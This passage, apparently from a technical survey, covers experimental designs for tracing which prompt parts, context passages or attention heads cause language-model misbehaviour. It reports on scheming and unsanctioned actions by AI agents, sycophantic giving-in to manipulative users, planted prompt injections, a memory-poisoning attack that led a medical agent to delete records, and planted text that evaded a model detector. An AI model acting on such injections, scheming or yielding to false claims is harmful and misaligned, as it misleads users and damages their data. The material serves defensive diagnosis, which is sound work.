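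The AI judge is another reason for caution. On transcripts that people had also labeled, its accuracy and precision were both 83%, and it missed no scheming. This is possible only if it flagged every transcript in the sample, so the check does not show whether it can identify innocent ones. If a stated goal makes the judge more likely to flag innocent behavior, part of the measured effect is judge error.

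### What would a fractional design have saved?

With two versions of each factor, a fractional factorial design could estimate the 12 main effects in the propensity study from 16 settings, instead of all 4,096 combinations. Including every version in the table would mean estimating 41 effects and a baseline, which requires at least 42 settings. A person could read that many settings and check each one for contradictions before the experiment starts.

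A fractional design would have divided the samples more evenly, but it would not necessarily have saved many, since the number needed depends mainly on how rare the behavior is. Only 11% of the samples had no goal instruction. If the misbehavior rate were similar with and without the instruction, an even split would have measured the difference equally well with about 40% as many samples. Järviniemi and colleagues chose uneven shares because they expected this to produce more unsanctioned actions, and so more data about their causes.

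With only 16 settings, each of the 12 main effects would be aliased with several two-factor interactions, meaning they would share an estimate. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025), a review of such designs, notes that aliasing is harmless only if the interactions involved are negligible. With random settings, the researchers can still separate main effects from interactions by adding the interactions to the regression.

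Sometimes an investigator wants to measure the interaction itself. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) varies three factors: whether the conversation has one turn or several, whether the treatment is evidence-based or alternative, and whether the user speaks of it positively or negatively. The risky cases are praise for alternative treatments and doubts about proven ones, so the effect of interest is the interaction between treatment and framing. The experiment uses all eight combinations. A four-run fraction could not distinguish that interaction from the effect of a longer conversation.

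Järviniemi and colleagues did little to examine interactions between factors. They tested whether efficacy had a larger effect when the model had a goal, no oversight or particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They went no further because interactions are harder to measure than main effects, are probably smaller, and may average out across models and scenarios.

For selected models and scenarios, the researchers drew 30 samples at each of many settings to see how much of the variation in behavior depended on the setting rather than on chance. A regression with the 12 factors and some scenario-specific details captured, on average, only about half of the variation that depended on the setting, and the 12 factors alone often captured much less. Interactions could account for some of the rest.

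### Averages that hide opposite effects

A factor with a small average effect can still matter if its effect reverses when another factor changes. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested neutral and security-focused wording in both the system prompt and the user's prompt. It measured recall, the share of true cases that the model caught, which is a stand-in for unsafe behavior. With a neutral system prompt, security-focused wording from the user raised the recall of Gemini 3 Flash from 52.8% to 67.4%. With a security-focused system prompt, the same wording lowered it from 98.5% to 85.7%. These changes nearly cancel when averaged, so the main effect of the user's wording was only 0.9 points, although it changed recall by 13 to 15 points under each system prompt.

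A larger experiment found the same kind of reversal in how models respond to manipulative users. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied one factor in the system prompt and four in the user's message. The system prompt told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could demand obedience, belittle the model, make approval conditional on a pleasing answer, or insist that the model accept the user's version of reality. The study tested all 32 combinations on six models, with about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. It measured how often the model answered correctly and how often it gave in when the user suggested a wrong answer. Both measures are stand-ins for unsafe behavior, though giving in to a user's false claim is a form of sycophancy.

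Telling the models to please the user lowered accuracy in all six and made them all more likely to give in, although that increase was not statistically significant for Qwen3-Max. Among the user factors, users' insistence on their own version of reality had the strongest effect overall. It multiplied GPT-5's odds of giving in by more than 100, based on the fitted coefficients.

Other effects changed direction from model to model. Demands for obedience raised accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max but lowered it in GPT-5 and the three smaller Qwen3 models. In the propensity study, filler increased unsanctioned actions in Anthropic's models and reduced them in Meta's. An investigator should screen the model that misbehaved, because an average over several models can hide a cause.

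Some interactions with the system prompt were also large. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, insisting on the user's version of reality had almost no average effect on giving in, but the coefficients imply that it multiplied the odds of giving in by 3.6 when the system prompt put truth first and by 0.4 when it put pleasing the user first. In the three smaller Qwen3 models, the corresponding interactions were close to zero, so the effects on the odds multiplied.

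An and colleagues estimated only the interactions between the system prompt and each of the four user factors. They could have used the same data to test whether two manipulative phrases reinforce each other, but they left those six pairs out of their regression. Sengupta studied five changes to a model's design and training with a half fraction, which tests half of the possible combinations. The same design would have let An and colleagues estimate all ten pairs with half the model calls, as long as interactions among three or more factors are small. Sengupta's half did not include the combination with everything off, so an investigator who wants a neutral prompt for comparison would need to choose the other half or add that combination.

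### Exactly three instructions per prompt

All these designs switch on many parts of a prompt at once, which may not work when the parts are instructions that compete for the model's attention. Xie and colleagues developed designs that switch on the same small number of candidates in every run. In their case study, described above, each of the 21 prompts contained three of 15 optional instructions for solving arithmetic problems. The experiment covered 4.6% of the 455 possible prompts of this kind.

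A good design of this kind balances how often each instruction appears and how often each pair of instructions appears together. A rarely used instruction gets an imprecise estimate. At three instructions per prompt, the 21 prompts have 63 places, so the most even arrangement uses 12 instructions four times and three instructions five times. If two instructions nearly always occur in the same prompts, the investigator cannot tell which of them changed the result. Each prompt contains three pairs, so at best 63 of the 105 possible pairs appear once and the other 42 never appear.

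Xie and colleagues used a computer program to search for a good design. The program starts from a random design and repeatedly turns one instruction off and another on in the same prompt, keeping the swap if it improves a weighted score of the two kinds of balance. It stops when no swap improves the score. They chose the weights by simulating experiments with plausible effect sizes, taken from a small pilot that tested each instruction alone on 50 problems.

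If the instructions have additive effects, testing them one at a time would take about 2.6 times as many model calls as an ideally balanced design with three instructions per prompt, for the same precision. It would take 4 times as many as a design with seven per prompt. Limiting each prompt to three instructions therefore loses part of the benefit of pooling. It also makes the design poor at finding joint causes, because any given pair of instructions appears together in at most one prompt.

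Fixing the number of instructions also means that the experiment measures only relative effects, because adding one instruction to a prompt requires removing another. Suppose that two of the 15 instructions each lower accuracy by 10 points and the rest do nothing. Those two would each appear to lower it by 8.7 points, and each of the other 13 would appear to raise it by 1.3. To learn whether an instruction really helps, the investigator has to compare it with a prompt that has no optional instructions.

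Xie and colleagues made that comparison on the language model Llama 3.1 8B with nine designs, including three versions of their own with tuned weights and one random design. For each design, they built one prompt from the three instructions with the best estimates and another from the three with the worst. They tested both prompts on 100 new problems and repeated the test ten times with different samples. The baseline accuracy was about 83%.

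| Design | Change with the three "best" instructions | Change with the three "worst" instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Best tuned design on the helpful side | +1.8 points (standard error 1.6) | Between −4.2 and −7.1 |
| Second-best tuned design | +1.1 (1.3) | Between −4.2 and −7.1 |
| Random design | +1.1 (1.3) | −6.7 |
| Default weights, no tuning | −0.4 | −4.2 |

Instructions that lowered accuracy were easy to find. In all but the third tuned design, eight of the nine, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points, mostly because of the instructions to set up equations before computing and to organize the information in a table.

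Helpful instructions were much harder to find. The best gain was only about one standard error above zero. Xie and colleagues point out that a model already at 83% has little room to improve. Another reason may be that the estimates are relative, so instructions that do nothing look helpful next to harmful ones.

Xie and colleagues argue that the random design did well by luck. Its estimates varied widely in precision, and only one instruction stood out in both of their statistical analyses, so a user would have had little reason to trust its ranking. That is a fair point, but the evidence from the tuned designs was also unreliable. The tuned design that best fitted the original data failed to find the harmful instructions, and the one with the largest gain had no statistically significant effects when the regression included all 15 instructions. With one experiment per design, the results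 are too noisy to show that careful balancing finds better prompts than random selection.

The case study measured accuracy, so it provides no direct evidence about unsafe behavior. Its strongest result is still encouraging for someone investigating misbehavior, who needs to find the harmful parts of a prompt and can ignore small benefits.

### Wording, order, length and parts that depend on each other

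A factor such as "an instruction to act independently" can be worded in many ways, but an experiment tests only specific wordings. Järviniemi and colleagues found that minor rewording of the user's request had almost no effect, whereas changes to the substance, such as what the AI should escalate, had large effects. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the accuracy of medical diagnoses, which changes in tone affected less than changes in content or format. Investigators can reduce the influence of any one wording by writing several versions of each factor and choosing among them at random.

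Patients' own questions mix many such features. Li and colleagues rewrote these questions as neutral medical descriptions, in effect removing a whole pool of features at once. The models' lists of possible diagnoses became shorter and more plausible but included fewer of the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss. The same change can look good or bad depending on which outcome is measured, and a test of the whole pool cannot show which feature was responsible.

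The order of the instructions is another hidden factor. Xie and colleagues always kept theirs in the same order, which makes the prompts comparable but leaves open whether the results hold for other orders. Fifteen instructions can appear in 1.3 trillion orders, too many to test. Shuffling them separately in each run would turn any influence of order into noise, but it would require more runs. For diagnosing one deployed prompt, keeping its order makes more sense.

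Each added part also makes a prompt longer, and length itself may affect behavior. Replacing each omitted instruction with harmless text of similar length separates the instruction's effect from the effect of length, but only if the content of that filler doesn't affect behavior. This is worth checking first, because filler had opposite effects on Anthropic's and Meta's models.

Some parts of a prompt or scenario make sense only when another part is present. A hint about how to pursue a goal is meaningless without the goal, so an experiment like that of Ruan and colleagues can't use every combination of parts. The investigator can combine the goal and the hint into one factor with three versions: no goal, a goal alone, and a goal with a hint.

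Järviniemi and colleagues faced this problem throughout. For example, they could not build goal conflict into the spam filter scenario and set its effect there to zero in the regression. They also varied goal conflict independently of goal instructions, so some samples described a conflict with a goal that the AI had never received. If conflict matters only to an AI that has a goal, its measured main effect is an average over samples with and without a goal.

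## Which passages in a context produced one bad output?

An investigator often starts with a single bad output rather than a rate measured over thousands of samples. Suppose the office assistant reads 200 passages from a long email thread and several web pages, then wrongly tells the user that the board has approved a payment. One passage may contain a planted instruction, or the assistant may have misread a legitimate one. The candidates are now the passages, and the investigator wants to find the few that led to this answer.

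The measured response is usually the probability of the original answer. The investigator removes some passages, gives the model the rest together with the answer, and calculates the answer's probability in one forward pass. This probability covers only one wording of the answer, so the last step should be to remove the suspected passages and let the model write a new answer.

### Random removals and a sparse fit

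Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, introduced a method that treats each sentence of the context as a candidate:

1. Keep each sentence with probability 1/2 and remove the rest. Do this 32 times or more.
2. Calculate the probability *p* of the original answer under each shortened context.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].
4. Fit the log-odds as a sum of contributions from the sentences present, using the Lasso to set most contributions to zero. Each sentence's contribution is its score.

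The effects of separate sentences are more likely to add up when they are measured in log-odds than in probability. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.01% with neither of two sentences, 1% with either one alone and 50% with both. In probability, almost all of the increase appears only when both sentences are present. In log-odds, the values are −9.2, −4.6 and 0, so each sentence adds about 4.6, and a fit without interaction terms can find both.

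In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and 32 runs, each with some of the sentences removed, were enough for a good fit. That agrees with Wainwright's formula for the Lasso, which gives about 21 runs for two causes among 98 candidates and 31 for three. Explaining any single phrase in the answer requires a new fit to the same runs, but no new model calls.

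Most of the tests used ordinary question answering and summarization, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted text in articles to control the model's answer. These attacks produced false statements, refusals and other unwanted answers, which are mostly stand-ins for unsafe behavior.

| Planted text | Model | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
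| Computer-optimized strings that cause a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| An instruction inside computer-optimized text | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarize the success rate as over 95%, which is roughly right for the three sets combined but not for the two small ones. One of the misses may be a correct attribution. The model refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the planted string.

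The method can fail when a statement follows from an earlier part of the answer. If the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence depends on the first, so removing passages from the context may barely change the second sentence's probability. Removing a sentence can also change what a pronoun in the next one refers to. An investigator can check the fit by setting aside a few random removals and seeing whether the scores predict their results.

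### Keeping the best groups and splitting again

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches the context in stages. The investigator chooses *K*, the number of passages to report. TracLLM splits the context into at most 2*K* groups, scores each group, keeps the *K* highest-scoring groups and splits those in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until only *K* single passages remain.

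For 200 passages and *K* = 5, the algorithm halves the context until there are more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25. After scoring these, it scores ten groups in each of the next four rounds, first of 12 or 13 passages, then 6 or 7, then 3 or 4, then 1 or 2. If any of the best five groups still contains two passages, it scores another six to ten groups in a last round. The total is 48 to 58 group scores.

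But each score takes many model calls. The main score estimates each group's Shapley value by adding the groups in 20 random orders and measuring how much each one raises the answer's probability. It averages only the largest fifth of these increases, because a group that causes the answer only in combination with another may add nothing if it is added first. This takes about 1,000 calls in all, although the context gets shorter every round. TracLLM repeats the search with two scores that take fewer calls, one from adding each group alone and one from removing it alone, and ranks each passage by the highest of its three scores.

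Like binary splitting, the search never returns to a group it has discarded. Wang and colleagues prove that it keeps every cause if there are at most *K* causes, the main scores are exact, and either any one cause is enough or all of them are necessary. Outside those conditions, it can lose a cause at an early split:

- If six of the first eight groups contain a cause and *K* is 5, at least one cause is lost immediately.
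- The random orders may miss a joint cause. If five passages in different groups must all be present, a group raises the probability only when it comes last of the five. In 20 orders, the chance that this never happens for a given group is about 1%, but in five orders it is 33%.
- Harmless passages also shift the probability a little, so a weak cause may rank below them.

The remedy for the first problem is to remove the reported passages and search again if the output has not changed. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.1 searches on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

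### Accuracy and time

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on 100 documents of about 11,000 words each, divided into 100-word passages. At five random places in each document, they planted the same instruction for Llama 3.1 8B to give a particular wrong answer. Every method reported five passages.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |
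| Each passage tested alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| ContextCite with 500 removals | 72% | 60% | 411 |
| Shapley sampling, 5 orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| Shapley sampling, 20 orders | 95% | 78% | 1,876 |
| Each passage removed alone | 17% | 13% | 192 |

A planted instruction could span two passages, so each document had about six malicious passages, and a list of five could not include them all.

Removing one passage at a time failed because the other copies of the instruction still worked. These copies may also explain why ContextCite did worse here than in its own tests. If any one of five copies is enough, a given copy matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one of every 16 random removals. About 31 runs out of 500, or two out of 32, are therefore useful for judging that copy.

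Testing each passage alone was as accurate as TracLLM and about 100 times faster. Pooling saves little in these inclusion tests because a call with 100 words of context takes far less computation than one with 11,000. Testing every passage alone processes about as much context as a single pass through the whole document.

Single-passage tests do worse when causes act together. In one experiment with GPT-4o-mini, one planted passage gave Bob's favorite phrase and another told the model to answer with it. Testing each passage on its own found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. In a second experiment with joint causes, the figures were 36% and 91%. When there was only one planted instruction, single-passage testing had 84% recall and TracLLM had 93%.

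To check that the passages were responsible, Wang and colleagues removed the five that TracLLM reported and ran the model again. With three copies of the instruction in each document, the attack success rate fell from between 77% and 96% to at most 3% on three datasets. They also tested an AI agent that works with medical records, where three of the 50 past cases in its memory taught it to delete data when a trigger appeared. Five versions of this attack succeeded 74% to 93% of the time before the removals and at most 7% of the time afterward.

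A quicker method is to ask a model which passages led to the answer. GPT-4o found 60% of the malicious passages in the documents with five planted instructions. When the planted text was false information instead, it found 88% on one dataset, but only 50% when the malicious texts included "Do not cite this passage". GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-6 Astra was far better at picking out planted messages in Chidichimo's experiments on conversations among agents.

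### Delta debugging

Software engineers face a similar problem when a long program triggers a bug and they want the shortest version that still does. *Delta debugging* finds one by repeatedly deleting parts. It is an adaptive relative of group testing, and its basic algorithm, ddmin, has three steps:

1. Split the input into two parts and test each alone. If one still produces the failure, keep only that part and start again.
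2. If neither does, remove each part in turn. If the failure survives, discard that part for good and return to testing the remaining parts.
3. If no part can go, split the input into twice as many parts and repeat. Stop when the parts are single items and none can go.

Suppose a context has eight passages, and the bad output needs both passage 1 and passage 8. Ignoring repeated tests, ddmin proceeds as follows:

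| Passages tested | Bad output? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4; 5–8 | Neither | All eight |
| 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | None | All eight |
| All but 1–2 | No | All eight |
| All but 3–4 | Yes | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 1; 2; 7; 8 (each alone) | None | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 2, 7, 8 | No | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 1, 7, 8 | Yes | 1, 7, 8 |
| 1, 8 | Yes | 1, 8 |

This takes 16 different tests. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) traces the same pattern in an eight-line program, where ddmin runs 28 tests because 12 of them are repeats.

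The set that ddmin returns is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single item from it stops the failure. A smaller failing set may exist, and the returned set may not contain every cause. If the context contains five copies of a planted instruction, ddmin returns one copy, and deleting that copy from the full context does not stop the bad output. To repair the context, an investigator must delete the returned set, check whether the bad output persists, and run the search again if it does. Collective Dependence Analysis, described above, instead looks for a set whose removal stops the behavior.

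With a single cause among 200 passages, ddmin needs at most 16 tests, two for each of eight halvings. In the worst case, it removes one passage at a time and tries removing nearly all the others before each success. The number of tests then grows with the square of the number of passages, to about 40,000 for 200, or about half that if the investigator stores earlier results. If removing a passage can never bring back an output that has stopped, the investigator can instead delete each passage in turn and put it back if the output stops, which takes 200 tests.

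That condition, called *monotonicity*, also lets an investigator skip tests. If passages 5 to 8 together don't produce the output, no subset of them can. In the example, this reduces the 16 tests to eight. The condition fails if one passage inhibits another, as a warning can.

Probabilistic versions of delta debugging use earlier results without relying on them completely. ProbDD estimates how likely each item is to matter and chooses deletions accordingly. Tao and Xue's method tracks how well the results so far fit monotonicity, and the better the fit, the more often it skips tests that monotonicity makes unnecessary. On computer programs, it produced slightly smaller results and took 22% less time than ProbDD and 59% less than Chisel, which uses reinforcement learning to choose tests. Tao and Xue did not test it on language models.

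Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied ddmin to a prompt containing a worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They shortened the example for six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two levels of randomness. A deletion counted as safe only if the model still gave the original formulas for two test inputs, and gave them again when the test was repeated. The study therefore used changes in the formulas as a stand-in for misbehavior.

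On average, ddmin removed 65% of the example's 1,749 characters (range 38% to 87%). One repeat was not always enough to rule out luck. In ten further trials, four of the six models reproduced the original formulas every time with randomness off, and only three did with it on. The shortened examples also depended on the model. When Alfageeh and colleagues tried each one on the other five models with randomness off, only eight of the 30 pairs matched the original formulas perfectly. As with screens of prompts, the investigator should use the model that misbehaved.

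### Smaller models and larger pieces

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed up the simplest removal test, which takes out one passage at a time. They combine several shortcuts:

- Reuse the model's calculations for all the text before the removed passage. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the tests 1.6 times faster.
- Remove whole paragraphs first, and test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
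- Calculate the original answer's probability with a smaller model from the same family. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88.
- Use the small model to shortlist sentences, and test only those on the large one. A shortlist of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model contained 85% of the sentences with unusually large effects.

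For example, an investigator could divide 200 passages into 20 groups of ten and remove each group in turn, then keep only the two most important groups and remove each of their 20 passages in turn. That takes 40 removals instead of 200, and the last 20 use a context only a tenth as long.

Together, the shortcuts made the tests more than 300 times faster but somewhat less accurate. On three question-answering datasets, AttriBoT's scores agreed with the exact one-at-a-time scores as well as ContextCite's did, and took a small fraction of the computing time.

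But that comparison favors AttriBoT, because ContextCite does not try to reproduce one-at-a-time scores. Those scores are a poor guide when causes are redundant, as the 13% recall in the planted-instruction test shows. A fast approximation of them is too, unless all copies of the cause are in one group. The small models may also be less reliable for misbehavior than for question answering, since they may not respond to the passage that misled the large model. Liu and colleagues expect AttriBoT to help detect malicious prompts, but their experiments covered question answering.

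### Choosing each removal from the results so far

ContextCite randomly picks which passages to remove, so many of its runs leave out the passages that matter. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each run based on the results of earlier ones. They treat this as a *bandit* problem, in which someone must divide a limited number of tries between options that look good and options that are still uncertain.

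The CAMAB method estimates each passage's contribution and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In each run, it draws a random value for every passage from the range its estimate allows and includes the passages whose values are positive. In the first run, each passage has a 50% chance of inclusion, as in ContextCite. After each run, CAMAB updates the estimates using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so later runs mostly include passages that seem to support the answer, along with some whose contributions remain uncertain.

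Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with ContextCite and with SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values from a weighted linear fit. They allowed each method 40 calls to Llama 3.1 8B, then removed the three sentences it ranked highest. The table shows how far the average log-probability fell after the removal. A fall of 0.69 means the typical token became half as likely.

| Task | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite |
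|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine facts from several documents | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.591 |
| Questions about one Wikipedia article | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.579 |
| News summaries | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.801 |

CAMAB's advantage over SHAP was largest with very few calls. On the questions that combine several documents, CAMAB scored 0.617 and SHAP 0.362 with 20 calls, but with 100 calls SHAP was slightly ahead, at 0.704 to 0.693. In a separate test with 40 calls, CAMAB's top-ranked sentence was one that people had marked as necessary in 78% of questions, compared with 68% for SHAP.

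These tasks are again stand-ins for misbehavior, and they do not show how CAMAB handles several copies of a planted instruction. It could settle on including all the copies, and removing any one would then change little. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that CAMAB can settle too early on a poor solution, and that methods with broader sampling may do better when many calls are available.

To trace the assistant's false claim about the board, the investigator could start by testing each of the 200 passages alone, since those calls are so short. The investigator would then remove the passages that raise the answer's probability and have the assistant answer again several times. If the claim persists, or if no passage has much effect alone, the causes may act jointly, and a pooled search such as TracLLM is worth its thousand calls. The investigator should also calculate the answer's probability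 with no passages. If it is already high, the claim may come from the model's training or the rest of the prompt.

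## Can internal features be screened in groups?

A model's internal activity produces a bad answer, whether the cause is a training document or a passage in the prompt. An investigator can intervene there too, by switching off parts of the model while it runs. Researchers sometimes switch off a whole layer, but Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, few enough to test one at a time. It has 1,024 attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. Neurons, the single units in a model's other layers, are far more numerous. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron separately at each token (a word or part of a word), which gives 2.7 billion candidates for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. An investigator can also switch off the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts.

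### 74 tests or 65,536?

Suppose an autoencoder has 65,536 features and five of them are necessary for some misbehavior. The counting bound is log₂ C(65,536, 5) ≈ 73.1, so a noiseless pooled search needs at least 74 yes-or-no tests. Testing each feature by removing it individually takes 65,536 tests.

Testing features in groups may not save much time, because a run can be as short as one forward pass. If a GPU handles 100 passes a second, testing every feature individually takes 11 minutes. Inactive features don't need testing, since zeroing them changes nothing. With 100 active features at each of 50 tokens, there are at most 5,000 features to test, which takes less than a minute.

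Pooling is more attractive when each run measures a rate, because measuring a rate takes many conversations. At 100 conversations per run, removing 65,536 features one at a time would take 6.6 million conversations. The ideal pool for five causes holds about 13% of the features, or 8,500, and the model may not work properly with that many removed. But even if only 1% can be removed at a time, about 100 tests, or 10,000 conversations, would cover every feature once.

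### What does "off" mean?

When an investigator switches off part of a model, they must replace its normal output with something else. *Zero ablation* uses zeros, *mean ablation* uses the part's average output over many texts, and *resample ablation* uses its output on a different text. Researchers often choose that text to contrast with the original. Kramár and colleagues pair a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China, so the test finds only the parts that respond differently to the two. An investigator studying misbehavior could pair the prompt that causes it with a similar one that the model answers safely.

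The choice of ablation method can reverse a result. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) zeroed a head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M. The score of the correct next word sometimes rose, even where the head had been raising that score. This happens because layer normalization rescales the model's total activity before it predicts a word. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the rescaling magnifies whatever remains. Among the words to which another head in that layer contributed most, the rescaling magnified the remaining activity at 100% with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resample ablation.

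Zero is a natural replacement value for autoencoder features, because most of them are at zero anyway. Mean ablation would slightly activate a rarely active feature wherever it is normally off. With either zero or mean ablation, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) leaves in place the part of the model's activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A cause in that part is not among the candidates, so screening the features cannot find it.

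### Random pools of attention heads

No published study appears to have used a formal group-testing or Plackett-Burman design on a model's internal features. The closest experiment is in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the attention heads behind mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming. All four abilities are stand-ins for misbehavior, and swearing is the most similar to it.

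To find the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, they zeroed a random 2% of the heads (about 20) in each of 100 runs, balancing the pools so that every head was zeroed about equally often. They measured accuracy on 100 problems, estimated each head's effect with a Lasso regression, and removed the five heads that seemed to matter most for accuracy. The table compares this with other ways of choosing five heads. The greedy search removes the most important head, retests the rest, and repeats.

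| Method | Runs | Mathematics | Coding | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | −55.4 | −20.0 | −87.5 | −59.3 |
| Each head removed alone | 1,024 | −47.9 | −17.0 | −59.9 | −43.4 |
| Balanced random pools | 100 to 200 | −48.4 | −16.0 | −85.4 | −34.5 |
| Unbalanced random pools | 100 to 400 | −39.5 | −9.4 | −85.4 | −28.3 |

*Change in performance, in percentage points, after removing the five chosen heads.*

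Balanced pools matched single removals on mathematics with a tenth of the runs. Their average drop over three searches was smaller, at 40.6 points, but grew to 52.4 points with 300 runs. Performance on general language tests fell by only 1 to 2 points. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros gave a similar drop in mathematics, 36.3 points.

Pooling was less reliable for identifying the right heads. With 100 runs, it found on average one of the top two heads, as ranked by single removals, and fewer than two of the top five. With 300 runs, the averages were 1.3 of the top two and 2.7 of the top five. Bair and colleagues point out that only two heads matter much for mathematics, so the order of the rest is mostly noise. That explains the misses among the lower-ranked heads, but an investigator looking for causes would want both of the top two.

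Small pools are part of the problem. If each run turns off 2% of the heads, each head is off in only two of the 100 runs, and the variance of its estimated effect is about 13 times as large as it would be if the head were off in half of them. At 1%, each head would be off only once, and no regression could separate the effects of the ten or so heads that shared a pool.

The saving also depends on knowing the right settings in advance. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three pool sizes. That adds up to 1,800 runs, more than it would take to remove each head individually.

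### Interactions between heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the heads of the same model. They tested groups of 96 heads, each group spanning three neighboring layers, and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. In early, middle and late layers, keeping the heads selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected with the Lasso or the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the effects in later layers.

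This study examined interactions and did not try to save runs. According to Bair and colleagues, it used 5,000 runs per group of layers, more than the 4,560 needed to test every pair of 96 heads once. They compared ProxySPEX with their own simpler method on mathematics, giving ProxySPEX 500 runs and their method 300. Each method chose five heads, and removing either set did about equal damage. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget, but it also had the advantage of searching only three layers, which included the two most important heads.

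### When a pool breaks the model

If the office assistant can no longer write emails at all, it will not send unapproved ones either. A removal test would therefore flag every part of the model needed to write emails.

Removing a single head can cause such damage. Bair and colleagues found three "universal" heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing one of them cut accuracy almost to zero on mathematics and to zero on coding. On one coding test, the model answered every question with the same function for checking prime numbers. A random pool of 2% of the heads has a 6% chance of including at least one of these three, while a pool of half the heads has an 88% chance. The investigator can find such heads first and leave them on throughout the screening.

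Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, also reduced the pool size because larger pools caused general damage. Quirke looked for the heads behind simple skills, such as arithmetic and comparing dates, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first 256 runs removed 32 heads each, and another 1,024 runs removed eight each. The pooled runs identified the dominant head for arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B and the top head for digit problems in Llama 3 8B, but they did not recover all the sets of five heads that had been identified by removing heads one at a time.

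Control tasks help separate a specific cause from general damage. Quirke subtracts the largest harm to any other skill from the harm to the skill under study. In Mistral 7B, removing the five supposed arithmetic heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 0.951 on arithmetic, but by 0.953 on another skill. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) instead uses a control that removes random groups of heads, each the same size as the suspect group.

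Bair and colleagues looked for attention heads responsible for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the top five heads lowered test scores by at most 3.2 points. In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head cut scores nearly to the level of guessing, but it did the same on a general knowledge test in the same multiple-choice format. The head therefore probably handles the format rather than the hazardous knowledge.

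### Backups and duplicates

Other parts of a model can compensate when one is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda measured such *self-repair* for single attention heads, on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. A removal test would underestimate the head's direct contribution by 60%.

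Researchers found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several families of models. When one of these heads was removed, other parts of the model usually made up for some of its contribution. Layer normalization may account for about 30% of this self-repair. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so an investigator cannot correct for it by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

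Pooling can reveal the combined effect of a head and its backup by removing both at once, but small random pools rarely contain both. If each run turns off 2% of heads, any given pair is off together in about one run out of 2,500. The greedy search handles backups better because it keeps the first head off while testing the others. In the table above, it damaged all four abilities more than single removals did, as expected if some heads back each other up. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses a similar search to check a list from one-at-a-time screening. The search stops after ten heads, or sooner if a new head adds less than 5% of the first head's effect.

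An autoencoder may split one concept among several features that are active together, so that removing one leaves much of the concept in place. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes grouping similar neurons before removing them, and an investigator could do the same with features.

Such correlations also mislead anyone who picks suspect features by how closely their activity tracks the behavior. Guo and colleagues studied this in four models on ordinary tasks, such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For features picked by one such method, a small change typically had 3% to 5% of the effect that the correlation implied. Much of the discrepancy came from other activity that varies along with the feature.

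### Scoring every feature from a few passes

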